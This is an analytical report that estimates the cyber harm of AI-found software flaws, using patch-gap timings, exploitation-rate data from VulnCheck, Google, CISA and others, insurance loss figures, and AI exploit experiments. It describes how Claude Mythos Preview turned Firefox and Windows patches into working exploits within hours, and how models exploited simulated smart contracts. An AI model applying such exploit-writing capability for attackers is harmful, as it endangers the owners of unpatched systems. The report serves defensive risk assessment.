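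The Firefox test used 18 security patches, released in February and March 2026, to the engine that runs web pages' code. For each patch, the model got the source code changes, the component's name, the severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the patch. It had no internet access and didn't see the report that led to the patch. It first had to produce an input that crashed only the old version, and then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file the engine wasn't supposed to be able to access. Each model had three attempts at each step, of up to three million tokens each.

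Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. For 21 flaws in the core of the operating system, the models received the old and new compiled programs, a reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public notice. An exploit had to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

| Claude Mythos Preview's results | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
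| Crashes | 14 | 18 |
| First crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All crashes | about 3 hours | within 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits by the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total. Mythos Preview was also much more reliable than Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Given 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, it succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 flaws, while the other two models each did so on only one.

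The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, which owners use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Microsoft presumably made these ratings with human attackers in mind, so once attackers have a comparable model, a low rating shouldn't lower q much in an estimate.

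### Comparing the exploits with the patch gap

The median Firefox fix was public for 19 days before its release. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had all eight exploits ready after half a day, leaving more than 18 days in which u was 1. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If every fix went into the next weekly update, the average wait would be about three and a half days, which is still several times longer than the model took to produce the exploits.

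Microsoft normally publishes Windows patches and the notices about them together, once a month, so attackers can't study a fix before customers can get it. But large organisations often install updates in stages. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing these updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices had received the update. Autopatch is fast compared with the patching in the Qualys data, where 68% of KEV records were still open a week after CISA had listed the flaw.

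These comparisons are good evidence that writing the exploit will no longer give most owners weeks to patch. They are weaker evidence about how many attacks will follow, because an attacker would have needed considerably more than these exploits:

- The Firefox exploits ran against the engine on its own, so an attacker would need further exploits to take over the computer, as with the V8 exploits in ExploitBench.
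- The Windows exploits work only for somebody who already has an account on the machine. They help an intruder go further, so they affect s and L more than the chance of the first break-in.
- Nobody had to deliver an exploit to a victim or avoid detection.

The times also make the model look somewhat faster than it is. For each flaw, the researchers counted the fastest of three attempts, and the 12-hour figure holds only if an attacker works on every flaw at once. For Windows, they had spent about two hours beforehand preparing the comparison files.

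The model produced no exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches or for 13 of the 21 Windows patches. With so few patches, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70% for Firefox, and it is nearly as uncertain for Windows. An estimate should therefore use a short T for perhaps 40% of flaws of this kind and a longer one for the rest, instead of setting T to half a day for every flaw. The 40% may be too low, because newer models have done better on exploit tests and a patient attacker wouldn't stop at three attempts.

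### Waiting for somebody to write the fix

The patching curve starts only when a patch exists. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* left open whether there was a hidden queue of unfixed flaws, and Anthropic's records of the flaws its models have found in open-source software show that there is one. By 22 May 2026, according to a copy of the figures on Openwall, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. On its public dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals:

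| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as genuine | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Between May and November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about 3. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 that remained, even if no new reports arrived. As of November, Anthropic had removed duplicates from the totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the true number of new reports was somewhat higher. But there may also be patches that Anthropic hasn't heard about.

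Independent counts show even fewer fixes. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a VulnCheck review that counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total is almost the same as on the dashboard, but the share fixed is 4% instead of 12%. An earlier VulnCheck review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard listed 421. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so part of the gap may be due to delayed record-keeping. By either count, around nine in ten of the reported flaws had no known patch.

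Not all of the unpatched flaws are urgent. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Even if only half of the unpatched flaws were serious, that would be more than 2,000.

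People are the bottleneck at every stage. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Once a flaw is reported, the maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to understand the report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing. Both open-source projects and companies' security teams tell VulnCheck that the volume of reports is overwhelming them.

Large vendors have published far more fixes. Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its number of patches to keep growing for some time. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. A single update can contain many fixes, but customers still have to test and install larger updates for more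 products. The patches also give attackers more to study. In the Windows experiment, the average cost was about $750 per patch attempted, including failed attempts. If other patches cost the same, trying all 1,400 would cost about $1 million, so most criminals would still have to choose which ones to try.

In an estimate of harm, an unfixed flaw has a u of 1 and a small q, because only its finders know about it. Its q rises if attackers find it independently, which becomes more likely as they get better models. A long delay also wastes some of the work. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, either because somebody else had found them or because an unrelated change had removed them.

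### How a fix can raise the risk for late patchers

Publishing a fix protects the owners who install it promptly, but attackers can use it to work out how to break into the systems of those who don't. Suppose there is a 2% chance, before the patch for the booking program comes out, that attackers will find the flaw themselves in the next month, and a 40% chance, once the patch is public, that they will turn it into an exploit. (Both figures are invented, although the second is close to Mythos Preview's success rate.) The risk of facing an exploit then falls from 2% to zero for a dentist who patches before the exploit is ready, and rises to 40% for a dentist who doesn't patch.

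Across all the practices, the patch reduces the number that will face an exploit that month only if

u(T) < (chance of an exploit without the patch) / (chance of an exploit with the patch)

which here is 0.02 / 0.4, or 0.05. Hardly any product gets that low. Even after a year, 9% of the KEV records in the Qualys data were open. By this calculation, most patches would do more harm than good in their first month.

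But the calculation understates the case for publishing the patch in two ways. It covers only one month, and attackers can still find an unfixed flaw in later months. It also assumes that attackers are unlikely to find the flaw without the patch. As they get better at finding flaws, the case for publishing fixes quickly gets stronger. If they had a model as good as the one that found the flaw, their chance of finding it might be 30% rather than 2%, which would raise the threshold from 0.05 to 0.75. In the Qualys data, u was below 0.75 within a week of the listing.

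The danger is greatest when a fix becomes visible before anyone can install it, as with the Firefox patches, or when owners never learn that a fix exists. According to figures on Openwall, 9 of the 97 flaws that maintainers had patched by May had no public security notice. An attacker can still find such a flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch, but an owner who relies on the CVE list to decide what to install would not know that the update is urgent.

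Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances to be worst affected, because many of them can be updated only at fixed times or only by the manufacturer. For these systems f is large and h is long. Their owners can do little about either, but they can lower the other factors, for example by taking the device off the open internet or blocking malicious requests at a firewall until a patch arrives.

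## Which flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit few disclosed flaws. For 2025, even the broadest count of exploited flaws is less than 2% of the CVEs published that year. So q, the probability that attackers use a flaw at scale, is small for an average flaw, and an estimate based on one campaign per new exploit could be far too high.

Most estimates of q start from the exploitation rate, the share of disclosed flaws that somebody has seen attackers use. This rate tends to overstate q, because a single failed attempt on a decoy is enough to count a flaw as exploited, while q refers to a campaign against many systems. But some attacks go unseen, which lowers the rate.

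### How researchers observe attacks

The best evidence that an exploit worked comes from incident responders, the specialists companies call after a break-in. They examine logs and affected machines to find out how the intruder got in. But many victims never call anyone, and those who do often keep the findings private.

Decoys let researchers record attacks without a victim. But they only attract attacks on the software that researchers chose to put on them, and a spy targeting one particular company has no reason to visit a decoy. Researchers also monitor unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an address with no computer behind it, so most of the traffic comes from people scanning large parts of the internet.

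Any single observer sees only a fraction of the attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws added to the company's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's own decoys, which are real vulnerable systems, recorded attacks on 61 of them, or 12%. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first most often, for 70 flaws.

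Targeted attacks are the most likely to go unseen. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, warns that its count of zero-days may be incomplete. Unseen attacks affect q less than they affect a count of all attacks, because a campaign against thousands of servers is hard to hide.

### The Log4Shell scans

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many programs use to record events. It let strangers run their own code on a server, and it became public on 10 December 2021. In *The Race to the Vulnerable*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022) tracked who searched for it over the next two months. They monitored four blocks of 256 unused internet addresses, one in the United States and three in Europe. Their monitor accepted connections and stored the message that followed, so they could pick out the messages aimed at Log4Shell. An ordinary monitor records only the request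 to connect, which doesn't show what the sender wants.

The first scans reached the American block late on 9 December and the European blocks 16 hours later. Activity peaked about a week after the disclosure. By January it had dropped to around 100 messages a day in Europe and 2,000 or fewer in the United States. Scanners known to be harmless appeared only in the first weeks, but malicious scanning continued.

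The sources the researchers saw depended heavily on which blocks they monitored. Of the 2,023 sources, 1,516 contacted only the American block and 123 only the European ones. A team with just the three European blocks would have found 507 sources, a quarter of the total. Traffic volume was an even worse measure of the number of attackers. On 19 and 20 December the American block received more than 40,000 messages a day, and 80% of them came from one address in Russia.

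It was also hard to tell attackers from researchers. An attacker's first message doesn't compromise the server, and a researcher counting vulnerable systems can send almost the same one. Hiesgen and colleagues used a commercial database to label the sources as malicious or benign, but many stayed unknown. This is a problem for CISA's catalogue, which leaves out scans.

Unused addresses also miss attacks that come before widespread scanning. The internet company Cloudflare saw an attacker use Log4Shell on 1 December, more than a week before the first scan reached any of the four blocks. Because these addresses run no software, they also can't show how many attacks would have succeeded. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers wanted to use the flaw, which bears on q, but it gives no evidence about s, the share of systems they compromised.

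### Flaws that AI found

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026) examined whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds. He combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 2.2%. For Project Glasswing alone, attackers had used 1 of 126 published CVEs, or 0.8%, but the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 4%.

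Across all flaws, VulnCheck's ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs was 1.4% for the same six months. Garrity found no evidence in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited than others.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 KEVs, which include flaws of any age, divided by the CVEs published in half a year. Of those KEVs, 148 (30%) were more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared, whereas the AI-found flaws are mostly recent because the tools are new. Only 191 of the 495 had evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.5% of the roughly 35,000 new CVEs implied by the 1.4% ratio.

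By that comparison, attackers use AI-found flaws more than twice as often as other new flaws. The real difference is probably smaller, because many of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than 31 days. The data are compatible with no difference or with a moderately higher q for AI-found flaws.

The 1,061 flaws may also be a poor sample. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that public data undercount AI discoveries because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers as saying that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". If he is right, AI has found tens of thousands of this year's flaws, and the labelled ones are mostly those whose finders wanted the credit.

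More recent figures for Anthropic's discoveries are lower but no more certain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had used 2 of 442 CVEs credited to the company, or 0.45%, by 9 November. The 95% interval is about 0.05% to 1.6%, which overlaps with the earlier result. Anthropic had made only 19% of its findings public by then. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, so nobody can match attacks to them.

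### Google's study

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18. The 141 flaws were still only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, or one in 431.

The growth was all in serious flaws. Markovic reports that the number of exploited flaws Google rated as high risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting these leaves 99 others in 2025 and 66 in 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. Google gives this rating when an exploit would work reliably and on a wide scale, with no major obstacle, as one of its analysts told Greig (2026), in *Google*. An estimate of harm should therefore rise by more than the number of exploited flaws, since high-risk flaws have a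 larger s and probably a larger L. (Google's analysts may also look harder at a flaw once attackers are using it, which would inflate the trend.)

Most of the growth also came from N-days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, an average that includes an unusual 22 in August. The remainder, the N-days, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and write exploits faster. Experiments by Xiao and colleagues show that models can do this, but the rise in N-days doesn't prove that attackers did.

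Half of the flaws that Google identified as likely AI discoveries allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own programs on the machine from a distance, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers tend to point their AI tools at important infrastructure. Other targets could produce a different result, but as long as researchers keep choosing these, the average q and L for all CVEs will probably be too low for the flaws that AI adds.

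Google's main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that attackers could use without logging in. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found it autonomously. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven days. The attackers stole data, gained higher privileges and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

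For a flaw like this, q is 1 and T is at most four days. On the patching curve for the booking program, u would be 0.88 on day 4, compared with 0.4 on day 30. The earlier attack would more than double the expected loss, and raising q from 0.1 to 1 would multiply it by a further factor of ten.

The BeyondTrust case shows that AI can find a flaw attackers badly want, but not how often this happens. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. It is also hard to say how much of the damage to attribute to AI. If the agent had missed the flaw, a human researcher might have published it a year later with the same result, or criminals might have found it first and used it before a patch existed.

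### Why the two rates differ

Google's 0.23% is about a sixth of VulnCheck's 1.4%. The gap isn't new, and other organisations' counts fall in between. For 2025, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 exploited flaws, Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* gives 446, and Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives around 240 additions to CISA's list.

| Counted by | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Relative to the 48,150 CVEs of 2025 |
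|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1.8% |
| Recorded Future | 446 | 0.9% |
| CISA | about 240 | 0.5% |
| Google | 127 | 0.3% |

VulnCheck collects reports from dozens of organisations, including several that protect WordPress sites. A third of its KEVs in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of those were in small WordPress add-ons. CISA lists only flaws that have a clear remedy. Of the 61 flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoys, only 12 were on CISA's list. Google's 2025 report on zero-days drew on its own investigations and outside reports it considered reliable, and Google probably built the newer count in a similar way.

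The same difference shows up for AI software. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in half a year. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026 but could confirm attacks on only a handful.

The number of CVEs has grown partly for administrative reasons, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Some of the fall in VulnCheck's ratio of KEVs to CVEs, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, may therefore have nothing to do with attackers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, shows both counts but deliberately does not divide one by the other.

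CISA's or Google's rate is probably closer to q when q is the chance of a large campaign, while VulnCheck's is better for the chance that anybody will try the flaw. All three rates need adjusting for a particular flaw because, as Recorded Future points out, attackers choose flaws in widely used software that they can exploit reliably and remotely. The booking program's q of 0.1 is about seven times VulnCheck's rate and 43 times Google's. That could be reasonable for a flaw that gives any stranger access to a practice's patient files, but it would be much too high for an average CVE.

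### More exploited flaws at a lower rate

The exploitation rate can fall while attackers use more flaws, because the number of CVEs can grow faster. In VulnCheck's data, KEVs rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while CVEs rose by 45%. The exploitation rate therefore fell to 76% of its previous value (1.10 / 1.45).

The gap was wider by October, according to figures from Cisco's security research unit reported in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Over a year, CVEs rose by 105% and additions to CISA's list by 37%. The rate of exploited flaws per CVE fell by a third (1.37 / 2.05 = 0.67), but a company running all of the affected software had 37% more attacked flaws to deal with. An estimate of total harm should therefore use the number of exploited flaws. The rate is useful mainly for choosing q for a single flaw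 when little else is known about it.

Microsoft's updates are an extreme case. The company used to publish about 100 advisories a month. In September 2026 it published 975, and attackers had already used three of the flaws. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had used one. The counts of used flaws date from the day of release, so they leave out later attacks.

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025.

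Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still puts the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November. That looks too high, because Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, shows 674 new listings in the first eight months of the year. To reach 1,400, the catalogues would have had to add more flaws in the next ten weeks than in those eight months. The 1.4% may be the figure from the first half of the year, in which case the current rate is lower.

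### Exploit prediction scores

An average rate treats all flaws alike. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates, for each CVE, the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, runs EPSS and updates the scores daily.

The model's inputs are public facts about a flaw, such as its age, the vendor, the type of mistake, the parts of its severity score, and whether exploit code is available or included in popular hacking tools. The model learns from records of past attacks which combinations of these facts tended to come before an attempt to exploit a flaw.

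A score covers only 30 days, so it needs converting for a longer period. If a flaw scores 0.02 and the risk stays the same, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. This is the chance of any attempt, so q for a large campaign should be lower. The scores are also less reliable for products that the sensors cover poorly. If decoys rarely imitate a product, the records will contain few attacks on it, and the model will give that product's flaws scores that are too low.

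Writing an exploit used to take days or weeks, so when one appeared online, it was a sign that the flaw was worth the effort and that other attackers could now use it. If a model can write an exploit privately in an hour, attackers don't need to wait for public code, and flaws without public exploit code will get scores that are too low.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that attackers use 5% of flaws with public exploit code and 0.5% of those without. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025, which leaves about 37,670 without. A model trained on these rates would predict attacks on 524 flaws in the first group and 188 in the second. If AI raises the second rate to 2%, attackers will use 753 flaws from the second group, where the model gives every flaw a low score. Ransomware gangs already use flaws without public exploit code, and without much help from AI. About a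 third of the 2025 CVEs they used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

AI also produces exploit code that doesn't work, which pushes other scores too high. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's researchers review supposed exploits on code-sharing sites. Fakes written by AI are now common for flaws in the news, and the researchers most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code. A prediction model that counts such entries as exploits would overrate the flaws they describe.

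FIRST can retrain the model on newer attacks only after they happen, so the scores will lag behind any sudden change in what attackers do. The order of the scores will probably remain more reliable than the probabilities themselves. A flaw that strangers can reach in popular software should still attract more attacks than one in an obscure program, even if attacks on both become more common.

### Whether past rates will hold

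Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview, thinks exploitation rates have been low because attackers lacked time. He compares the 240 or so additions to CISA's list in 2025 with about 4,000 flaws rated "critical" in severity that year, a ratio of 1 to 17. If critical flaws are generally usable, attackers didn't use most of the flaws they could have. Chauvin expects AI to remove the time constraint, so that attackers will use nearly every flaw they can exploit. Critical flaws were about 8% of the CVEs in 2025, so the average q could rise from 0.5% to 8%.

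The assumption that attackers can use critical flaws is doubtful. Ni8mare and NGINX Rift both have very high severity scores, but perhaps fewer than 1% of servers had the settings that an attack needs. Even attackers with unlimited time would have little reason to use a flaw that gives access to only a few dozen servers.

Writing exploits also doesn't seem to have been the main constraint on attackers. VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs from 2025 but recorded first attacks on only 884 flaws that year, some of them from earlier years. Many of those exploits don't work, but even if only a quarter do, attackers had working code for about 2,600 new flaws, about three times the number first recorded as attacked that year.

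One explanation for the low rates is that attackers need only a few flaws. A gang with a reliable way into a popular firewall gains little from a second exploit that opens the same firewalls. Old flaws also keep working on unpatched systems. In the first week of September 2026, decoys still recorded attempts to use flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. If this is the main reason, cheaper exploits will change q very little.

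Chauvin could reply that attackers are short of labour for the work that follows the exploit, since somebody has to run each intrusion, find the valuable files and negotiate the ransom. He expects AI to take over much of this work too, which would make less valuable victims worth attacking. But attackers could carry out more intrusions by using the same few exploits on many more systems, in which case s would rise and the number of exploited flaws would hardly change.

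In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025, although the number of CVEs had grown enormously. Either a fixed number of attackers or a fixed need for new flaws would produce this pattern. As attackers get better AI, the number should climb well above 200 if labour was the limit, but not if the limit was the need for new flaws. The rise in N-days in Google's data is an early sign of such a climb, but VulnCheck's data don't show it yet.

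The low rates for 2026 are weak evidence against Chauvin because defenders got the strongest models first. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that even when Anthropic widened access to its restricted models in October, it did so through three tiers for defenders. We don't yet know what q will be when criminals have a model this good, but they have started to use weaker ones. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack.

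The defenders' lead could also lower q permanently. Chauvin personally estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, has found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Suppose a program has 100 severe flaws. When searching took scarce human labour, defenders and attackers might each have found 5 of them. If they searched independently, attackers would on average have had 4.75 flaws that defenders didn't know about. If defenders now find 75 and attackers still find 5, that average falls to 1.25.

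The result changes once attackers have equally good models. If they also find 75 flaws and the two searches are independent, they are left with 75 × 0.25, or about 19 flaws, four times as many as at the start. If both sides use the same model and find the same flaws, attackers are left with none. Chauvin expects a large overlap, which would favour defenders. The calculation covers only zero-days, but each fix also raises the risk for those who patch late, so Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, though he thinks defenders will benefit in the long run.

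Many of this year's flaws have also had little time to be exploited. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days. Only 39% of the exploited flaws had such evidence within 31 days, and 70% within a year. If those shares apply to new flaws, a group in which 0.5% are known to be exploited after one month will eventually reach about 1.3%. The eventual share will probably be higher, because fewer CVEs were published in earlier years, so the data contain fewer late attacks than this year's flaws will produce.

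The median was 120 days in 2025, so attacks seem to be coming sooner, but the median would also fall if attackers moved from old flaws to new ones without writing exploits any faster. The share of KEVs with evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

These uncertainties matter a lot for a forecast. Suppose the number of CVEs doubles again, to 200,000 a year. If attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of them, as on VulnCheck's count, there would be 2,800 exploited flaws. If they instead exploit the same number as in the first half of 2026, there would be about 990. If they exploit every critical flaw, as Chauvin's argument implies, and 8% of flaws are still critical, there would be 16,000. When CVEs last doubled, CISA's additions rose by 37%. The same rise from 990 would give about 1,360 exploited flaws. That seems a better central estimate than 2,800 until attackers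 have models as good as the defenders' best.

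## What a compromise costs

The last factor in the formula, L, is the mean loss per compromise. The number of vulnerable systems is a poor guide to L, because most compromises cause little loss, a few cause a great deal, and some systems serve thousands of organisations. For example, a scan would count a dental practice's server and its hosting company's control panel as one system each, but an intruder who gets into the server can harm one practice, while an intruder who gets into the hosting company can harm all of its customers.

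### Typical losses and average losses

Some of the best data on losses come from insurance. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had a recorded loss. The claims come from CyberAcuView, which large cyber insurers founded to pool their claims data. Half of the claims with a recorded loss cost more than $83,000, a tenth cost more than $920,000, and one in forty cost more than $5 million.

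In a group of 1,000 such claims, the 25 most expensive would total at least $125 million, and the 500 cheapest at most $41.5 million. Verizon deliberately doesn't publish the mean but puts it in the seven-figure range, so it is at least 12 times the $83,000 median. Since L is a mean, using the median instead would make an estimate too low by a factor of at least 12.

Losses also rise with the size of the victim. The median loss was about $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The costliest 2.5% of claims started at about $1 million for the smaller companies and $22 million for the larger ones. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), companies with revenue of at least $2 billion made only 235 of the 9,171 claims it sorted by size (3%), but 56 of the 122 claims that reached $5 million (46%).

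We can use the figures for small companies to check the $30,000 assumed for the booking program. If their losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve, a median of $38,000 and 2.5% of losses above $1 million imply a mean of about $150,000. But L also covers compromises that never lead to a claim, such as those where the intruder installs a cryptocurrency miner or never comes back. If one compromise in five causes a loss like those in the claims and the rest cost almost nothing, L is 0.2 × $150,000, or $30,000. The one in five is a guess, and the true fraction is hard to measure because owners can't report intrusions they don't notice.

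### Losses by type of incident

Public records show much higher losses than claims do. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored, found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million for publicly reported incidents from 2015 to 2024. The median is seven times Verizon's, probably because incidents tend to reach the public record through lawsuits, company filings and disclosure laws, which miss many small losses.

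| Type of incident | Source | Median loss | Costliest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | Verizon, claims | about $55,000 | occasionally $10 million |
| Attack on a service provider | Verizon, claims | $141,000 | 2.5% above $12 million |
| Faulty or malicious software from a supplier | Verizon, claims | $253,000 | 2.5% above $100 million |
| Accidental disclosure or insider misuse | Cyentia, public records, 2024 | $6,900 | 10% above $1.6 million |
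| System intrusion | Cyentia, public records, 2024 | $1.3 million | 10% above $7.4 million |
| Ransomware | Cyentia, public records, 2024 | $3.2 million | 10% above $27.6 million |

Many of these losses don't involve software flaws. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a supplier and persuades a company to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account. Even in break-ins, attackers use stolen or misused accounts more often than they exploit flaws. In the Cyentia Institute's latest figures, they used valid accounts in 46% of the incidents with an identified technique and exploited a public-facing application in 34%. An estimate for a software flaw should therefore take L from intrusions and ransomware instead of from all incidents.

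Much of the loss depends on whether the victim has to stop working. Business interruption appeared in about 10% of Verizon's claims but accounted for 22% of the costs. Among ransomware claims, 48% included neither a ransom payment nor the cost of restoring data, perhaps because the attackers failed to encrypt anything important. So even the number of ransomware attacks is only a rough guide to the damage.

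The claims data are biased in both directions. Verizon left out the 45% of claims with no recorded loss, most of which presumably cost less than the policy's deductible. If nearly all of those cost less than $83,000, only about 27% of all claims cost more than that, and the true median is below $83,000. But the data also exclude uninsured losses and damage to reputation, and count losses only up to the policy's limit. The limit matters most for software from suppliers, where the recorded losses above $100 million are policy limits, so the real losses were higher. Lawsuits can also add costs years later.

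Police figures greatly understate ransomware losses. The FBI recorded $32.3 million in ransomware losses for 2025, according to CyberScoop. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, puts annual insured cyber losses at $4–6 billion for the same year. The FBI's total is less than 1% of that, yet ransomware made up 39% of small companies' claims in Verizon's data. Most victims evidently don't tell the FBI what an attack cost them. Fraud dominates the FBI's figures. A list from IC3, its internet crime centre, starts with $8.6 billion lost to investment scams and $3 billion to business email compromise.

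Old loss data also need adjusting. Verizon found that the median claim rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while US consumer prices rose by 23%.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread between computers through a flaw in Windows. It reached 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites an estimate of $8 billion for the total cost. US officials counted about 300,000 infected computers, which gives roughly $27,000 per computer.

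NotPetya followed in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it first entered many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Worldwide counts of infected computers are unreliable, but the shipping company Maersk reported reinstalling 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and put its loss at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck reported about 40,000 infected computers and claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

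| | Computers | Loss | Loss per computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, worldwide | about 300,000 | $8 billion | $27,000 |
| NotPetya at Maersk | 49,000 | $300 million | $6,100 |
| NotPetya at Merck | about 40,000 | $1.4 billion | $35,000 |

The same malware cost Merck almost six times as much per computer as it cost Maersk. Multiplying Maersk's loss per computer by the number of computers at Merck would have predicted a loss of about $245 million. Part of the gap may exist because Merck was suing its insurers and had a reason to count every loss. The WannaCry figure is also uncertain, and another widely quoted estimate of $4 billion would halve the loss per computer.

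WannaCry demanded $300 per computer. The average loss was about 90 times that, and few victims paid, so the attackers' income would be a very poor measure of the harm.

### Smart contracts

Smart contract balances are public, so exposure can be measured in dollars. A successful exploit moves the money immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says that these contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion.

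Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this property in a study for Anthropic and the research programme MATS. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and gave each of ten models up to eight attempts per contract on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Together the models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

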